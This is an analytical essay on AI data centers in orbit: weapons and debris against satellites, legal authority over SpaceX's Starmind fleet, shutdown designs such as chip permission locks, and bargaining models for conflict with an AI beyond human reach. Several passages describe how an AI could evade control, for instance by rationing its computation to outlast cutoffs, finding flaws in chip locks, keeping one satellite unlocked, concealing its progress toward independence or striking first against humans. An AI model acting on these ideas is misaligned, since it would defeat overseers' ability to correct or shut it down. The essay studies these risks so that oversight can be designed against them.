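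Time would be a bigger problem for attackers than money. Without resupply, a fleet of 100,000 satellites would lose about 9 percent of its chips each year anyway. To double that rate in the first year, attackers would have to shoot down about 9,000 satellites, at a cost of $180 billion, and no country has built anywhere near that many interceptors.

For now, missiles look useful against a small fleet of satellites but much less so against a large one. Cheaper interceptors would change that. The United States plans a missile-defense system called Golden Dome that may include interceptors in orbit, and the Secure World Foundation notes that these could also attack satellites. If mass production brought the price of an interceptor below $5 million, shooting down an AI1 satellite would cost less than replacing it.

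### Destroying everything at once

An attacker may not need one interceptor for each satellite, because debris from one hit can destroy others. That makes the attack cheaper, but the debris can hit anyone else's satellites as well as the AI's, and in the higher parts of low orbit it can stay up for decades or longer.

Enough debris might set off a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome, in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse used a simple model in which the number of objects in low orbit, *N*, changes each year by

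*L* − *λN* + *βN*²

Here *L* is the number of new objects people launch, *λ* is the share that falls or gets removed, and *β* measures how often objects collide and break up. Collisions increase with the square of the number of objects, *N*, because doubling *N* doubles both the objects that can hit something and the objects they can hit. With values Moorhouse considered reasonable, *N* grows about tenfold in 35 years. That is far too slow to matter, because without resupply the fleet would wear out much sooner.

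A nuclear explosion would do more damage much sooner. On July 9, 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast in an artificial radiation belt. Over the following months, the belt crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Britain's first. The electromagnetic pulse also put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

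The U.S. Space Force says Russia is developing a satellite that can carry a nuclear weapon. Stein thinks this is partly because large constellations such as Starlink contain too many satellites to shoot down individually, and partly because the United States may put interceptors in orbit. In 2024, analysts at CSIS wrote that Russian space weapons could make parts of space unusable for up to a year.

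One warhead might therefore do more damage than thousands of interceptors, but it might not disable an AI completely. Google's AI chip held up well in radiation tests, so some shielded AI chips might outlast the ordinary satellites around them.

The threat would also be hard to believe. The explosion would damage every country's satellites, including those of the country responsible, and would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Forethought called such an explosion "the orbital equivalent of salting the earth." The United States has more satellites to lose than any other country, so an AI could reasonably doubt that an American president would carry out the threat.

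The threat would be more believable from a country with less to lose. Stein noted that an explosion would harm Russian satellites too, but Russia depends on low orbit less than the United States does, and North Korea depends on it even less. The governments that could make this threat most believably may therefore be the ones other countries would trust least with it, and they might prefer to use it against the United States.

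A government that was sure it was about to lose control to an AI might accept the damage. Moorhouse didn't think losing the use of low orbit would be an economic catastrophe, since the private space industry is worth about $1 trillion. The greater danger was losing the satellites that detect missile launches and help verify arms-control agreements, which could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. An AI that understood this would expect governments to hesitate until they were certain they were losing control, and could try to keep them in doubt.

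### Could debris keep an AI from leaving Earth?

People might also try to stop an AI from expanding by making low orbit too dangerous to cross. Moorhouse estimated how much debris that would take. The average number of fatal collisions that a rocket suffers on its way through is

*E* = *nσvT*

where *n* is the number of dangerous objects per cubic meter, *σ* is the area the rocket exposes to them, *v* is the relative speed and *T* is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is *e*^(−*E*). A rocket crosses the most crowded region in about eight minutes, so at present debris would destroy only about one in two million.

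| Debris in low orbit | Fatal collisions per satellite per year | Fatal collisions per launch | Launches that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0000005 | Nearly all |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 2 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the mass | 100 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 6,000 tons of fine debris, released deliberately | 5,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 60,000 tons of fine debris, released deliberately | 50,000 | 100 | Effectively none |

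Every row after the first uses pessimistic assumptions. The second row shows why debris is a much greater threat to satellites than to rockets. If an ordinary satellite met fatal debris twice a year on average, few satellites would last long, but 199 out of 200 rockets would still get through. An accidental cascade might therefore destroy an AI's fleet in low orbit but would do little to stop the AI from sending machines to the Moon.

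Deliberately blocking launches would be very difficult. Even 6,000 tons is three times the payload that all the world's rockets carried to orbit in 2024, and Moorhouse thought the amount needed might really be 10 to 1,000 times higher than these estimates. Small pieces also fall out of orbit, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

Rockets could also carry shields. The International Space Station has thin outer sheets that break up small debris before it reaches the wall behind. If shielding stopped 99 percent of otherwise fatal hits, the average number of fatal hits in the last row would fall from 100 per launch to one, and 37 percent of rockets would get through. Moorhouse called the study a rough note but expected that rockets would eventually get through.

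Blocking launches could also help an AI whose machines were already on the Moon, because debris around Earth would keep people from going after them. Moorhouse considered a version of this where somebody builds self-sufficient industry beyond Earth and then stops everyone else from leaving. Debris from the Moon would probably take three to six months to settle into low Earth orbit, which would give people time to respond.

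Stopping an AI's expansion into space would be easier before launch. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to disable, and a government can close its own without using force. But closing them would not stop machines that had already left Earth, and machines on the Moon would be much harder to attack than those in low orbit.

### The Moon and beyond

Few weapons reach even the higher Earth orbits. The Secure World Foundation found no sign that Russia's Nudol missile could threaten anything above low orbit, and thought China's missiles for higher orbits were probably still experimental. The U.S. Space Force was less cautious, pointing to a 2013 Chinese launch that peaked at 30,000 kilometers, not far below the 36,000 kilometers where many communications satellites orbit.

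*How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight the First Space War*, an article from Georgetown University, goes further and concludes that no satellite system is out of range today. That conclusion seems too strong, because the article's evidence for the highest orbits is a weapon that China is only suspected of testing. Even if the conclusion is right, the Moon is more than ten times as far from Earth as the satellites in those orbits.

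No country is known to have tested a weapon against a target on the Moon or in deep space. But space agencies have hit objects there for scientific reasons. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into an asteroid about 160 meters wide, 11 million kilometers from Earth. The mission cost more than $300 million and the flight took ten months. The asteroid could not maneuver or defend itself, and astronomers had been tracking it for years.

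An AI would have time to react to an attack. A satellite in low orbit might have ten minutes' warning of a missile, and changing its speed by one meter per second would put it about 600 meters from where it would otherwise have been. A solar collector in deep space that made the same speed change with 200 days' warning would end up roughly 17,000 kilometers away. The weapon could change course too, but only if it or its owner could still track the collector.

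Other weapons lose much of their effect at that distance. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so one fired from the ground would be about 590,000 times weaker at the Moon than at a satellite 500 kilometers up. A nuclear explosion near the Moon wouldn't create a lasting radiation belt, because the Moon has no global magnetic field to trap the particles, so the bomb would have to go off close to its target.

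Lunar factories would be easier to hit in one respect, because mines and power plants can't move. But their owner could bury the computers under several meters of soil, and would have days of warning before an ordinary spacecraft arrived. An AI that could run a mine on the Moon could probably build defenses too. People could shorten the warning by keeping weapons near the Moon, but they would have to start years before knowing whether the weapons were needed, and rival countries would reasonably feel threatened.

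### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might not have to attack an AI in space if they could deter one another from building a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that such a standoff, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is already emerging on Earth. Under MAIM, a country holds back from building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

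The rivals would start with spying and covert tampering. If that failed, they could openly attack the project's computers or power supply with cyberweapons, and later resort to bombing its data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff in which rivals could go as far as destroying the supply chain for AI chips. Physical attacks on data centers have already happened, though so far as part of ordinary wars. According to the Lowy Institute, drones attacked data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

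Some of this would carry over well to orbit. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted companies to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't endanger the people living there, and orbit is far from any city. The satellites would also need chips from the same factories on Earth, which rivals could threaten.

Other parts would work less well. Rivals would have fewer ways to tamper with the equipment after launch because there would be no staff on board to bribe. They could still try to hack the ground segment, but if that failed, only more open and dangerous methods would remain. Spreading the computers over thousands of satellites would also protect them, much as a bunker would. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed fortifying data centers because sabotage deters nobody if it can't succeed. They compared this restraint to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet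 Union limited their missile defenses to keep nuclear deterrence stable. By the same reasoning, rival governments might want to limit the size of one another's orbital fleets.

Rivals would also struggle to tell which satellites were dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted inspections to distinguish threatening projects from everyday AI services. Rivals could find a satellite with a telescope but couldn't see whether it was answering customers' questions or helping to design a more powerful AI. Inspectors could examine the hardware before launch, but the operator could upload different software later.

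*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, identifies two key assumptions behind threats of sabotage: that governments can monitor progress toward dangerous AI, and that they can intervene before it arrives. Early orbital data centers probably wouldn't affect either assumption much, because companies would still train their most advanced models on Earth, where rivals could attack the training sites. Sabotage would become a weaker threat if training moved into orbit, and weaker still if the fleet grew from 1,000 satellites to 100,000.

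*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* rejects deterrence by sabotage as unrealistic. It proposes making important infrastructure harder to destroy by spreading it out, even across planets. This could protect a country from a surprise attack by its rivals. But if the country lost control of an AI running on that infrastructure, spreading it out would also protect the AI from anyone trying to shut it down, including the country itself.

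*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to critics that the right stabilizing measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a workable system of deterrence. But deterrence could only influence governments and companies that could still call off a project. If an AI had already taken over an orbital fleet, the fleet's owner might want other countries to destroy it. Those countries would need working weapons and would have to persuade everyone else with satellites nearby to let them fire.

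## Who has legal authority over AI in space, and how a switch could be kept

A government would need to know which government was responsible for a fleet of satellites before asking it to shut the fleet down or let others shoot at it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including every major space power, usually makes that easy to establish. But the treaty doesn't give the responsible government a way to reach the satellites, so an AI in orbit could ignore a country's laws even while fully subject to them.

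### The Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming any part of outer space as territory, whether by declaring it theirs, using it or occupying it. A data center in Texas falls under American law because Texas is part of the United States, but no country can extend its borders to an orbit or a lunar crater. No country could therefore ban a foreign factory on the Moon by claiming to own the site.

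The Outer Space Treaty gives countries authority over their own companies and the space objects they register. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision." This is stricter than most international law, under which governments don't usually answer for private companies. Article VIII gives the country that registers a space object "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. A satellite registered in the United States is therefore under American law wherever it goes, much as a ship at sea is under the law of the country whose flag it flies.

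These rules largely refute the claim that orbital processors would be "Legal Ghost Ships" subject to no country's law. JURIST accepted that the United States would keep jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware and was more concerned about the data. It asked which country's regulator could issue a warrant if a breach happened 500 kilometers up, since Indian or European privacy law might also apply. Several regulators could probably act, so the problem might be too many applicable laws. European privacy law covers companies that serve people in the European Union wherever they process the data, and a regulator could fine SpaceX's European business.

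JURIST's stronger point was that a court can't seize a server in orbit. A court can have jurisdiction over a satellite without being able to enforce the law on it. An American judge could order SpaceX to turn off a satellite, and could fine or jail executives who refused. That would work as long as SpaceX's staff still controlled the satellite. If the satellite had stopped responding to them, the order would still be valid but would accomplish nothing, whereas on Earth the judge could send marshals to switch off the power.

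Governments of other countries would have even less influence. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that during the conflict between the United States and Iran, the US government pressured commercial satellite operators into halting sales of images of the region. Washington didn't need to interfere with any satellite, and customers elsewhere had no say. Countries that rented computing from an American fleet would be in the same position.

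The treaty has gaps that an AI company could exploit. Shipowners often register their vessels in countries with lenient rules, and satellite operators might try the same. They would have fewer countries to choose from, because a 1975 convention allows only a country that launched the satellite, arranged the launch or provided the launch site to register it. For a launch from Texas, the United States would always be one of those countries.

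Machines built in space are a harder case. Article VIII covers objects "launched into outer space," and a robot that another robot made from lunar soil was never launched. The article also mentions objects constructed on the Moon, but that wording was presumably meant for bases that astronauts would assemble. A government would probably be responsible for a factory that one of its companies had started and was still running. It is unclear who would be responsible if an AI had taken the factory from the company, and a legal answer would be of little practical use.

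### The Starmind license

In the United States, the FCC does much of the supervising of satellites, and its authority comes from its control of radio frequencies. Its order on SpaceX's Starmind data centre satellites is 14 pages long (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that SpaceX applied in January for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, and that the FCC approved six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX must meet four deadlines to keep the license.

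| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Their total power, at 150 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 150 kilowatts |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 15 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 75 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 150 gigawatts |

Smith (2026) explained in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC sets deadlines like these so that a company can't hold on to frequencies that others want. SpaceX could therefore lose its authorization if it builds too slowly. A company that waited until 2033 to launch its first satellite, perhaps to test its safeguards, would have two years to launch the next 99,999.

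The FCC hasn't decided what should happen to the higher satellites when they retire. It normally requires satellites in this part of space to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their missions. SpaceX asked to move some satellites from above 600 kilometers into other Earth orbits or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred the request because SpaceX had given it too little information, according to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Four of the six approved bands are above 600 kilometers, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it can use them, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). In January, the FCC had also put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 kilometers, SatNews (2026) reported.

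None of the conditions these outlets reported concerns stopping the computing or requires SpaceX to disclose what the satellites are computing. Twice a year, the company has to report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often its operators have acted to avoid a close approach.

The conditions on radio could even make an emergency shutdown harder. If the lasers failed, or an AI had taken control of them, the shutdown command would have to travel over Starmind's backup radio link. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* noted that SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference on that link and must immediately suspend any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

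The FCC also declined to require an environmental review. According to Radar Digital, the agency relied on an October 2026 decision that treats licensed space operations as outside the country under environmental law. This is closer to a legal vacuum than anything JURIST described, because the agency that licensed the satellites decided that an American law didn't cover them. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. Congress did so for patents in 1990, when it extended patent law to American space objects. A law requiring AI systems to have an off switch should be equally explicit that it applies in orbit.

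### When a company holds the switch

Someone who wanted to turn off a data center on Earth could go to the developer, the landlord, the electric utility or the telecom carrier. For Starmind, SpaceX would fill all four roles, now that it owns the AI developer xAI.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but its prospectus said Musk would keep about 82.4 percent of the votes (Follow the Grift, *Space Force launch order, July 2026 ($1.16 billion)*, 2026). Other shareholders therefore couldn't outvote him if he refused to turn the satellites off or turned them off for bad reasons.

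Some of SpaceX's competitors would depend on it too. Starcloud plans to launch its next satellite on a Falcon 9 in January 2027 and a much larger one on Starship, and has ordered Starlink lasers to connect its network, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. SpaceX could therefore cut off several companies' AI systems at once if a government asked it to, but the government would have nobody else to ask if SpaceX refused.

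The US government could put a great deal of pressure on SpaceX by canceling its licenses, arresting executives, seizing control centers or closing the launch site at Starbase. Under Section 706 of the Communications Act, a president can also close radio stations during a war or national emergency, and this power would probably cover Starlink's ground stations. But all these measures act on people and property on Earth. Officials who took over a control center would still need SpaceX's engineers and encryption keys to send a command, and closing the ground stations would isolate the satellites but leave them running.

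The government also needs SpaceX. Follow the Grift reported that in July 2026 the Space Force ordered 18 launches from the company under three contracts worth $1.6 billion in total, and that federal records list only one offer for the largest contract. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, gave SpaceX another $2.29 billion to build the backbone of a military communications network. Shutting SpaceX down would disrupt the military, so the company might doubt that an administration would do it.

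In a clear emergency, SpaceX would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic did in June. SpaceX's staff live in the United States, and its owner has a fortune to lose there. Delay seems more likely than open defiance, because the company's engineers might not believe their AI was dangerous, and officials without their own access to the satellites would struggle to prove it.

One remedy would be to give the government its own key. Suppose SpaceX and a federal agency each had a 10 percent chance of failing to act in a real emergency, and a 1 percent chance each year of shutting the fleet down without good reason. If either could shut it down alone, the switch would fail in 1 percent of emergencies, but the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 2 percent a year. If both had to agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall to 0.01 percent a year, but the switch would fail in 19 percent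 of emergencies.

Letting either party stop the satellites looks better, because SpaceX could restart them after a mistake, while a failure to stop a dangerous AI might be permanent. The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the two parties' failures are unrelated. An AI that had deceived SpaceX would presumably try to deceive the agency too. A second key wouldn't settle Conner's objection to the president's control over AI releases, because a president could use the key to punish a company or favor its rivals.

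### Ways to keep a switch

A shutdown key works only if the satellites respond to it. Governments could try to ensure that the satellites respond, and could also limit what an AI would gain by ignoring the key.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | When it would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| License conditions | The FCC, or its equivalent in another country | When the operator defied the regulator or lost control of the satellites |
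| Permissions that chips must renew | Chip designers, and whichever agency issued the permissions | When the AI broke the lock or got chips without one |
| Disposal by default | Regulators, by approving only low orbits | When satellites flew higher or could refuel |
| Payload inspection | Officials at factories and launch sites | When the operator changed the software after launch, or launched from a country without inspectors |
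| Limits on manufacturing off Earth | Governments that had agreed to them | When a capable country refused, or when a factory no longer needed Earth |

International radio rules already require satellites to carry devices that let their operators silence their radios by remote command. These rules are meant to prevent interference, so they don't cover lasers or computing. A license could build on this precedent by requiring a satellite's processors to stop on command, and to stop by themselves after perhaps 30 days without a valid signal from the ground. The regulator could test this every month by picking a few working satellites at random and telling SpaceX to switch them off.

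The FCC is an awkward choice to enforce a shutdown requirement. It has ruled that astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, and it might well decide the same about computing unless Congress gave it the authority. If SpaceX broke a shutdown condition, revoking its license would also take away its right to use the emergency radio link, so the FCC would do better to stop approving new satellites. In July 2026 the agency adopted a "licensing assembly line" (FCC, 2026), with standard criteria meant to speed up approvals. A shutdown test could become one of those criteria, though the reform was designed to remove rules.

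Permissions built into the chips would depend less on the operator. Under this proposal, each chip would run only with a digitally signed message authorizing a set number of calculations. The chip would check the signature and count down as it worked. A month's permission for an H100 running at full speed would cover about 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations. If the agency stopped sending messages, every chip would halt once it had used up its authorized calculations.

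The permission messages would be easy to deliver. A fleet of 100,000 satellites with 72 GPUs each would need 7.2 million messages a month. If each message were a kilobyte, a single 100-gigabit-per-second laser link could carry them all in less than a second. The method would also work far from Earth, since a 22-minute delay hardly matters when a chip needs only one message a month. But an AI that saw the cutoff coming could ration its remaining calculations. By running at a tenth of full speed, it could make a month's permission last ten months, so the chips would also need secure clocks that made permissions expire.

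Permissions also have security problems. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep the chips running indefinitely, and anyone who blocked the messages for long enough could shut the chips down. An AI might find a flaw in the lock by studying identical chips on the ground and share it with the whole fleet. The chips already in orbit don't have such locks, so any chip launched before the rule took effect could keep running without permission.

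The Commerce Department could use export regulations, its usual legal tool, to require locks on chips that companies sell abroad, but those regulations don't count a launch into space as an export. The department would need a new rule to require locks on chips bound for orbit, even American-made chips launched on American rockets.

Disposal by default is the simplest measure, and the FCC has partly adopted it by deferring a decision on whether SpaceX may retire satellites to orbits around the Sun. The FCC was concerned only with debris, but low satellites burn up if they stop maneuvering, so the deferral also preserves a slow off switch. If the FCC eventually allows retirement to solar orbits, it should first make sure that the satellites' computers can't be turned back on, because most of the chips would probably still work and an AI might have reason to revive them.

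Payload inspection would mainly support the other measures, by checking before launch that locks and timers were present. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already reviews what American rockets carry for risks to safety and national security, but it leaves matters the FCC regulates to that agency. Neither agency examines what a satellite's processors can do. SpaceX would have to launch about 12,500 satellites a year from 2027 to meet its 2035 deadline. Inspectors couldn't take each one apart, but they could catch widespread cheating by checking a sample. If 1 percent of the satellites lacked a working lock, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

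Random checks would be much worse at finding a single hidden exception. An AI that only wanted a safe copy of itself might need just one satellite without a lock. JURIST proposed building "observer algorithms" into the hardware, which would continuously send regulators proof that a satellite was following the rules. That might reveal whether the software had been changed after launch, but regulators would still need some way to stop the satellite.

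Foreign inspectors would need a new agreement before they could examine satellites. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's installations on the Moon, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but it doesn't apply to satellites orbiting the Earth. Governments could later use the article to check whether a lunar factory was making chips.

Chip-making would be the most important manufacturing to limit, because an AI that made its own chips could get around both the locks and a launch ban. Governments could permit most lunar industry but forbid lithography machines and other chip-making equipment. They would have a fair chance of noticing violations early on, because the equipment for an advanced chip factory is very heavy. A factory for simpler chips might be much easier to hide.

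The main obstacle to a limit on chips is that it would have to bind every country able to build on the Moon. In 1979 the United Nations adopted an agreement under which countries would jointly regulate lunar mining, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A country that expected to lead in space industry would have even more reason to refuse a limit on chips.

A broader agreement may be easier to reach. In a statement from his office on November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks on AI systems. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia, India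 and Japan, which together carry out most of the world's launches.

The countries could easily sign a general promise to keep control, but it would be hard to enforce. For satellites, they could make the promise more specific without amending any treaty. Article VI already obliges them to supervise their companies continuously, so they could agree that supervising an AI satellite includes being able to stop it, and invite one another to watch tests of the shutdown. This would be much easier to negotiate while only a handful of these satellites exist than after 2035, when SpaceX's license requires it to have 100,000.

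## How bargaining would change if the threat of shutdown faded

Governments may fail to agree on a way to keep the ability to shut AI down, or agree too late. People would then have to deal with an AI they could shut down only in part, or only by accepting heavy losses. They could still bargain with it, though probably on worse terms. Political scientists have studied similar situations between countries whose relative strength is changing. Their models suggest that the most dangerous time would come while people could still shut the AI down but expected to lose that ability soon.

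### What a threat is worth in a negotiation

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out how two people might divide the gains from a deal. His answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. In the simplest case, each gets that amount and they split the rest equally. Someone who would do well without a deal therefore gets more from one.

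If two countries can't reach a deal, they may fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) describes two countries dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each a 50 percent chance of winning the $100. War is worth $30 on average to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

The same reasoning works for humans and an AI that both want something, such as energy or computing power. Call the total 1. If they fought, humans would win all of it with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing. Winning would mean disabling enough of the AI's machines to stop it. The conflict would cost humans *c*ₕ and the AI *c*ₐ, as shares of the total. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*ₕ to humans and 1 − *p* − *c*ₐ to the AI, so both do better with a deal if the human share *x* satisfies

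*p* − *c*ₕ < *x* < *p* + *c*ₐ

Nash's solution is the midpoint of this range, *p* + (*c*ₐ − *c*ₕ)/2. The table uses invented numbers to show how the range moves.

| Situation | *p* | *c*ₕ | *c*ₐ | Human shares that both sides prefer to fighting | Nash's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI's computers are on Earth | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70% to 90% | 80% |
| Many of them are out of reach | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% to 60% | 50% |
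| Nearly all of them are out of reach | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0% to 15% | 7.5% |
| All are on Earth, but people depend heavily on the AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% to 90% | 60% |

Moving computers off Earth weakens the human position in two ways. It lowers *p*, and it lowers *c*ₐ because the AI would lose less in a conflict on Earth. In the third row, people could end up with almost nothing and still have no reason to fight.

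Weakness alone wouldn't cause a conflict in this model, because some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, as long as fighting destroys something of value. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that a weak country would rather make concessions, however large, than fight, if it knew its opponent's strength and the concessions would settle the dispute.

In the model, the two sides can divide what they are arguing about. People could compromise on whether an AI keeps running by letting it run on fewer chips or for fewer hours. Fearon thought few disputes between countries were impossible to divide, since one side can usually pay the other or give way on something else.

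### Why they might fight anyway

Countries sometimes misjudge each other. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct Russia's misjudgment without explaining how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work. If both countries in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no deal could satisfy both.

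An AI could get better terms by proving that it had enough spare computers in orbit to survive a shutdown, but the proof might reveal where to attack them. A government with a secret anti-satellite weapon would have a similar reason to keep quiet, since disclosing the weapon might help the AI defend against it.

Even if the two sides agree on how strong each is, they may fight because one is growing stronger and can't bind itself to keep today's terms. This is called a commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both countries would prefer a guarantee that the rising one won't exploit its position later. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once that country is dominant, so the declining one may attack while it still can.

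An AI building its own industry in space would be gaining power relative to people. It might offer them permanently generous terms, and it might even be sincere, but people could not enforce the agreement once the AI was out of their reach.

Suppose humans expect their chance of winning to fall once, from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and never recover. They do better by acting now if

*p*₁ − *c*ₕ > (1 − *δ*) + *δ*(*p*₂ − *c*ₕ)

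Here *δ* is the weight people give to the time after the fall, and 1 − *δ* is the weight they give to the time before it. The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most they could get by waiting. Until the fall, the AI might let them have everything. Afterward it would set the terms and offer only *p*₂ − *c*ₕ, the least they would accept without fighting. The formula assumes that the costs of a conflict last, so *c*ₕ reduces what people have in every later period too.

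If *p*₁ is 0.8, *c*ₕ is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.7. Waiting is worth 0.73 if the later chance of winning, *p*₂, stays at 0.8, but only 0.46 if it falls to 0.5. The two options are equal when *p*₂ is about 0.77, so a fall of less than four percentage points would be enough to make fighting better.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the odds of a conflict that has never happened. The result also depends heavily on who sets the terms after power shifts. Fearon let the rising side set them, as the formula does, while Powell let the declining side make the offers. The table uses the same numbers as before and sets *c*ₐ at 0.1.

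| Who sets the terms after the fall | What humans then get | Humans do better by acting now if *p*₂ is below |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | *p*₂ − *c*ₕ | 0.77 |
| Neither, so they use Nash's split | *p*₂ | 0.67 |
| Humans | *p*₂ + *c*ₐ | 0.57 |

Humans who cared less about the future would wait longer to fight. A government that thought mainly about the next election might give the future a weight of 0.5. Even with the AI setting the terms, *p*₂ would then have to be below 0.5 for fighting to look better. But an AI with nearly all of its computers out of reach could push the humans' chance of winning well below all of these thresholds.

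### The years before self-sufficiency

People have little reason to rush to shut AI down now, because it can't run without them. They would also have little reason to attack an AI that had become fully independent and moved out of reach, because they would almost certainly lose. The danger of conflict is greatest in between, when people can still win but expect that to change. The AI could foresee this, which would give it a reason to hide its progress toward independence or attack first.

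Moving first could also make victory more likely. Suppose humans have an 80 percent chance of winning if they strike first, but only a 50 percent chance if the AI has already copied itself to hidden computers. If fighting would lose each side 10 percent of what is at stake, humans would insist on at least 70 percent of the total to give up a first strike, while the AI would let them have at most 60 percent. Fearon showed that when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, at least one side would gain by breaking any peaceful deal. Here the advantage is 30 percentage points and the combined losses are 20.

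Some concessions also change the balance of power, as when countries bargain over high ground such as the Golan Heights. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell extended, a country keeps giving up territory without a fight as long as each loss weakens it only slightly, but it may fight over a mountain pass whose loss would weaken it suddenly. Powell found that if war would destroy a share *d* of what both sides want, a sudden shift of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. If war would destroy 20 percent, a shift of 25 percentage points is enough.

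A chip factory on the Moon could suddenly shift power toward the AI, because it would end the AI's dependence on chips from Earth. People might therefore tolerate years of lunar mining and solar panel production, then decide to fight over the first lithography machine. A large stockpile of chips would make the shift less sudden, but people would then have lost much of their power before anyone built the factory.

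The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quoted, argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon noted that even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in striking first, they didn't reason as coldly as leaders do in the models. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might force the United States to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment." The United States never attacked, although it knew the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing.

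It is also unclear how much a preventive attack would achieve. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticized theories like Powell's for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. The same question applies to AI. If people destroyed one orbital fleet and another company launched a new one two years later, they would be back in the same position, with fewer satellites and more debris. The formula treats the benefits of winning as permanent, so it makes preventive action look better than it probably is.

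An AI that wanted to avoid a fight could offer to remain dependent. It might leave chip-making on Earth, for example, or accept chips that stop working without regular permission. This offer would be much easier to believe than a promise of good behavior, because inspectors could check it and because it would keep *p* from falling.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems economic rights as another way to avoid a fight. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people.

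| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein said the exact numbers don't matter, only how they rank.

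The right to make contracts and own property would add enforceable trade as an option. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force.

That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein wrote that counting later trades for less would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But the total might then never reach 5,000, however long trade continued. If each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before, one trade a year forever is worth only 30 to each side, and it would take about 167 trades a year to make peace worth more than a successful attack. That isn't many for the economy they imagine, which has billions of contracts, so their argument still holds, but only if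 trade stays frequent and valuable.

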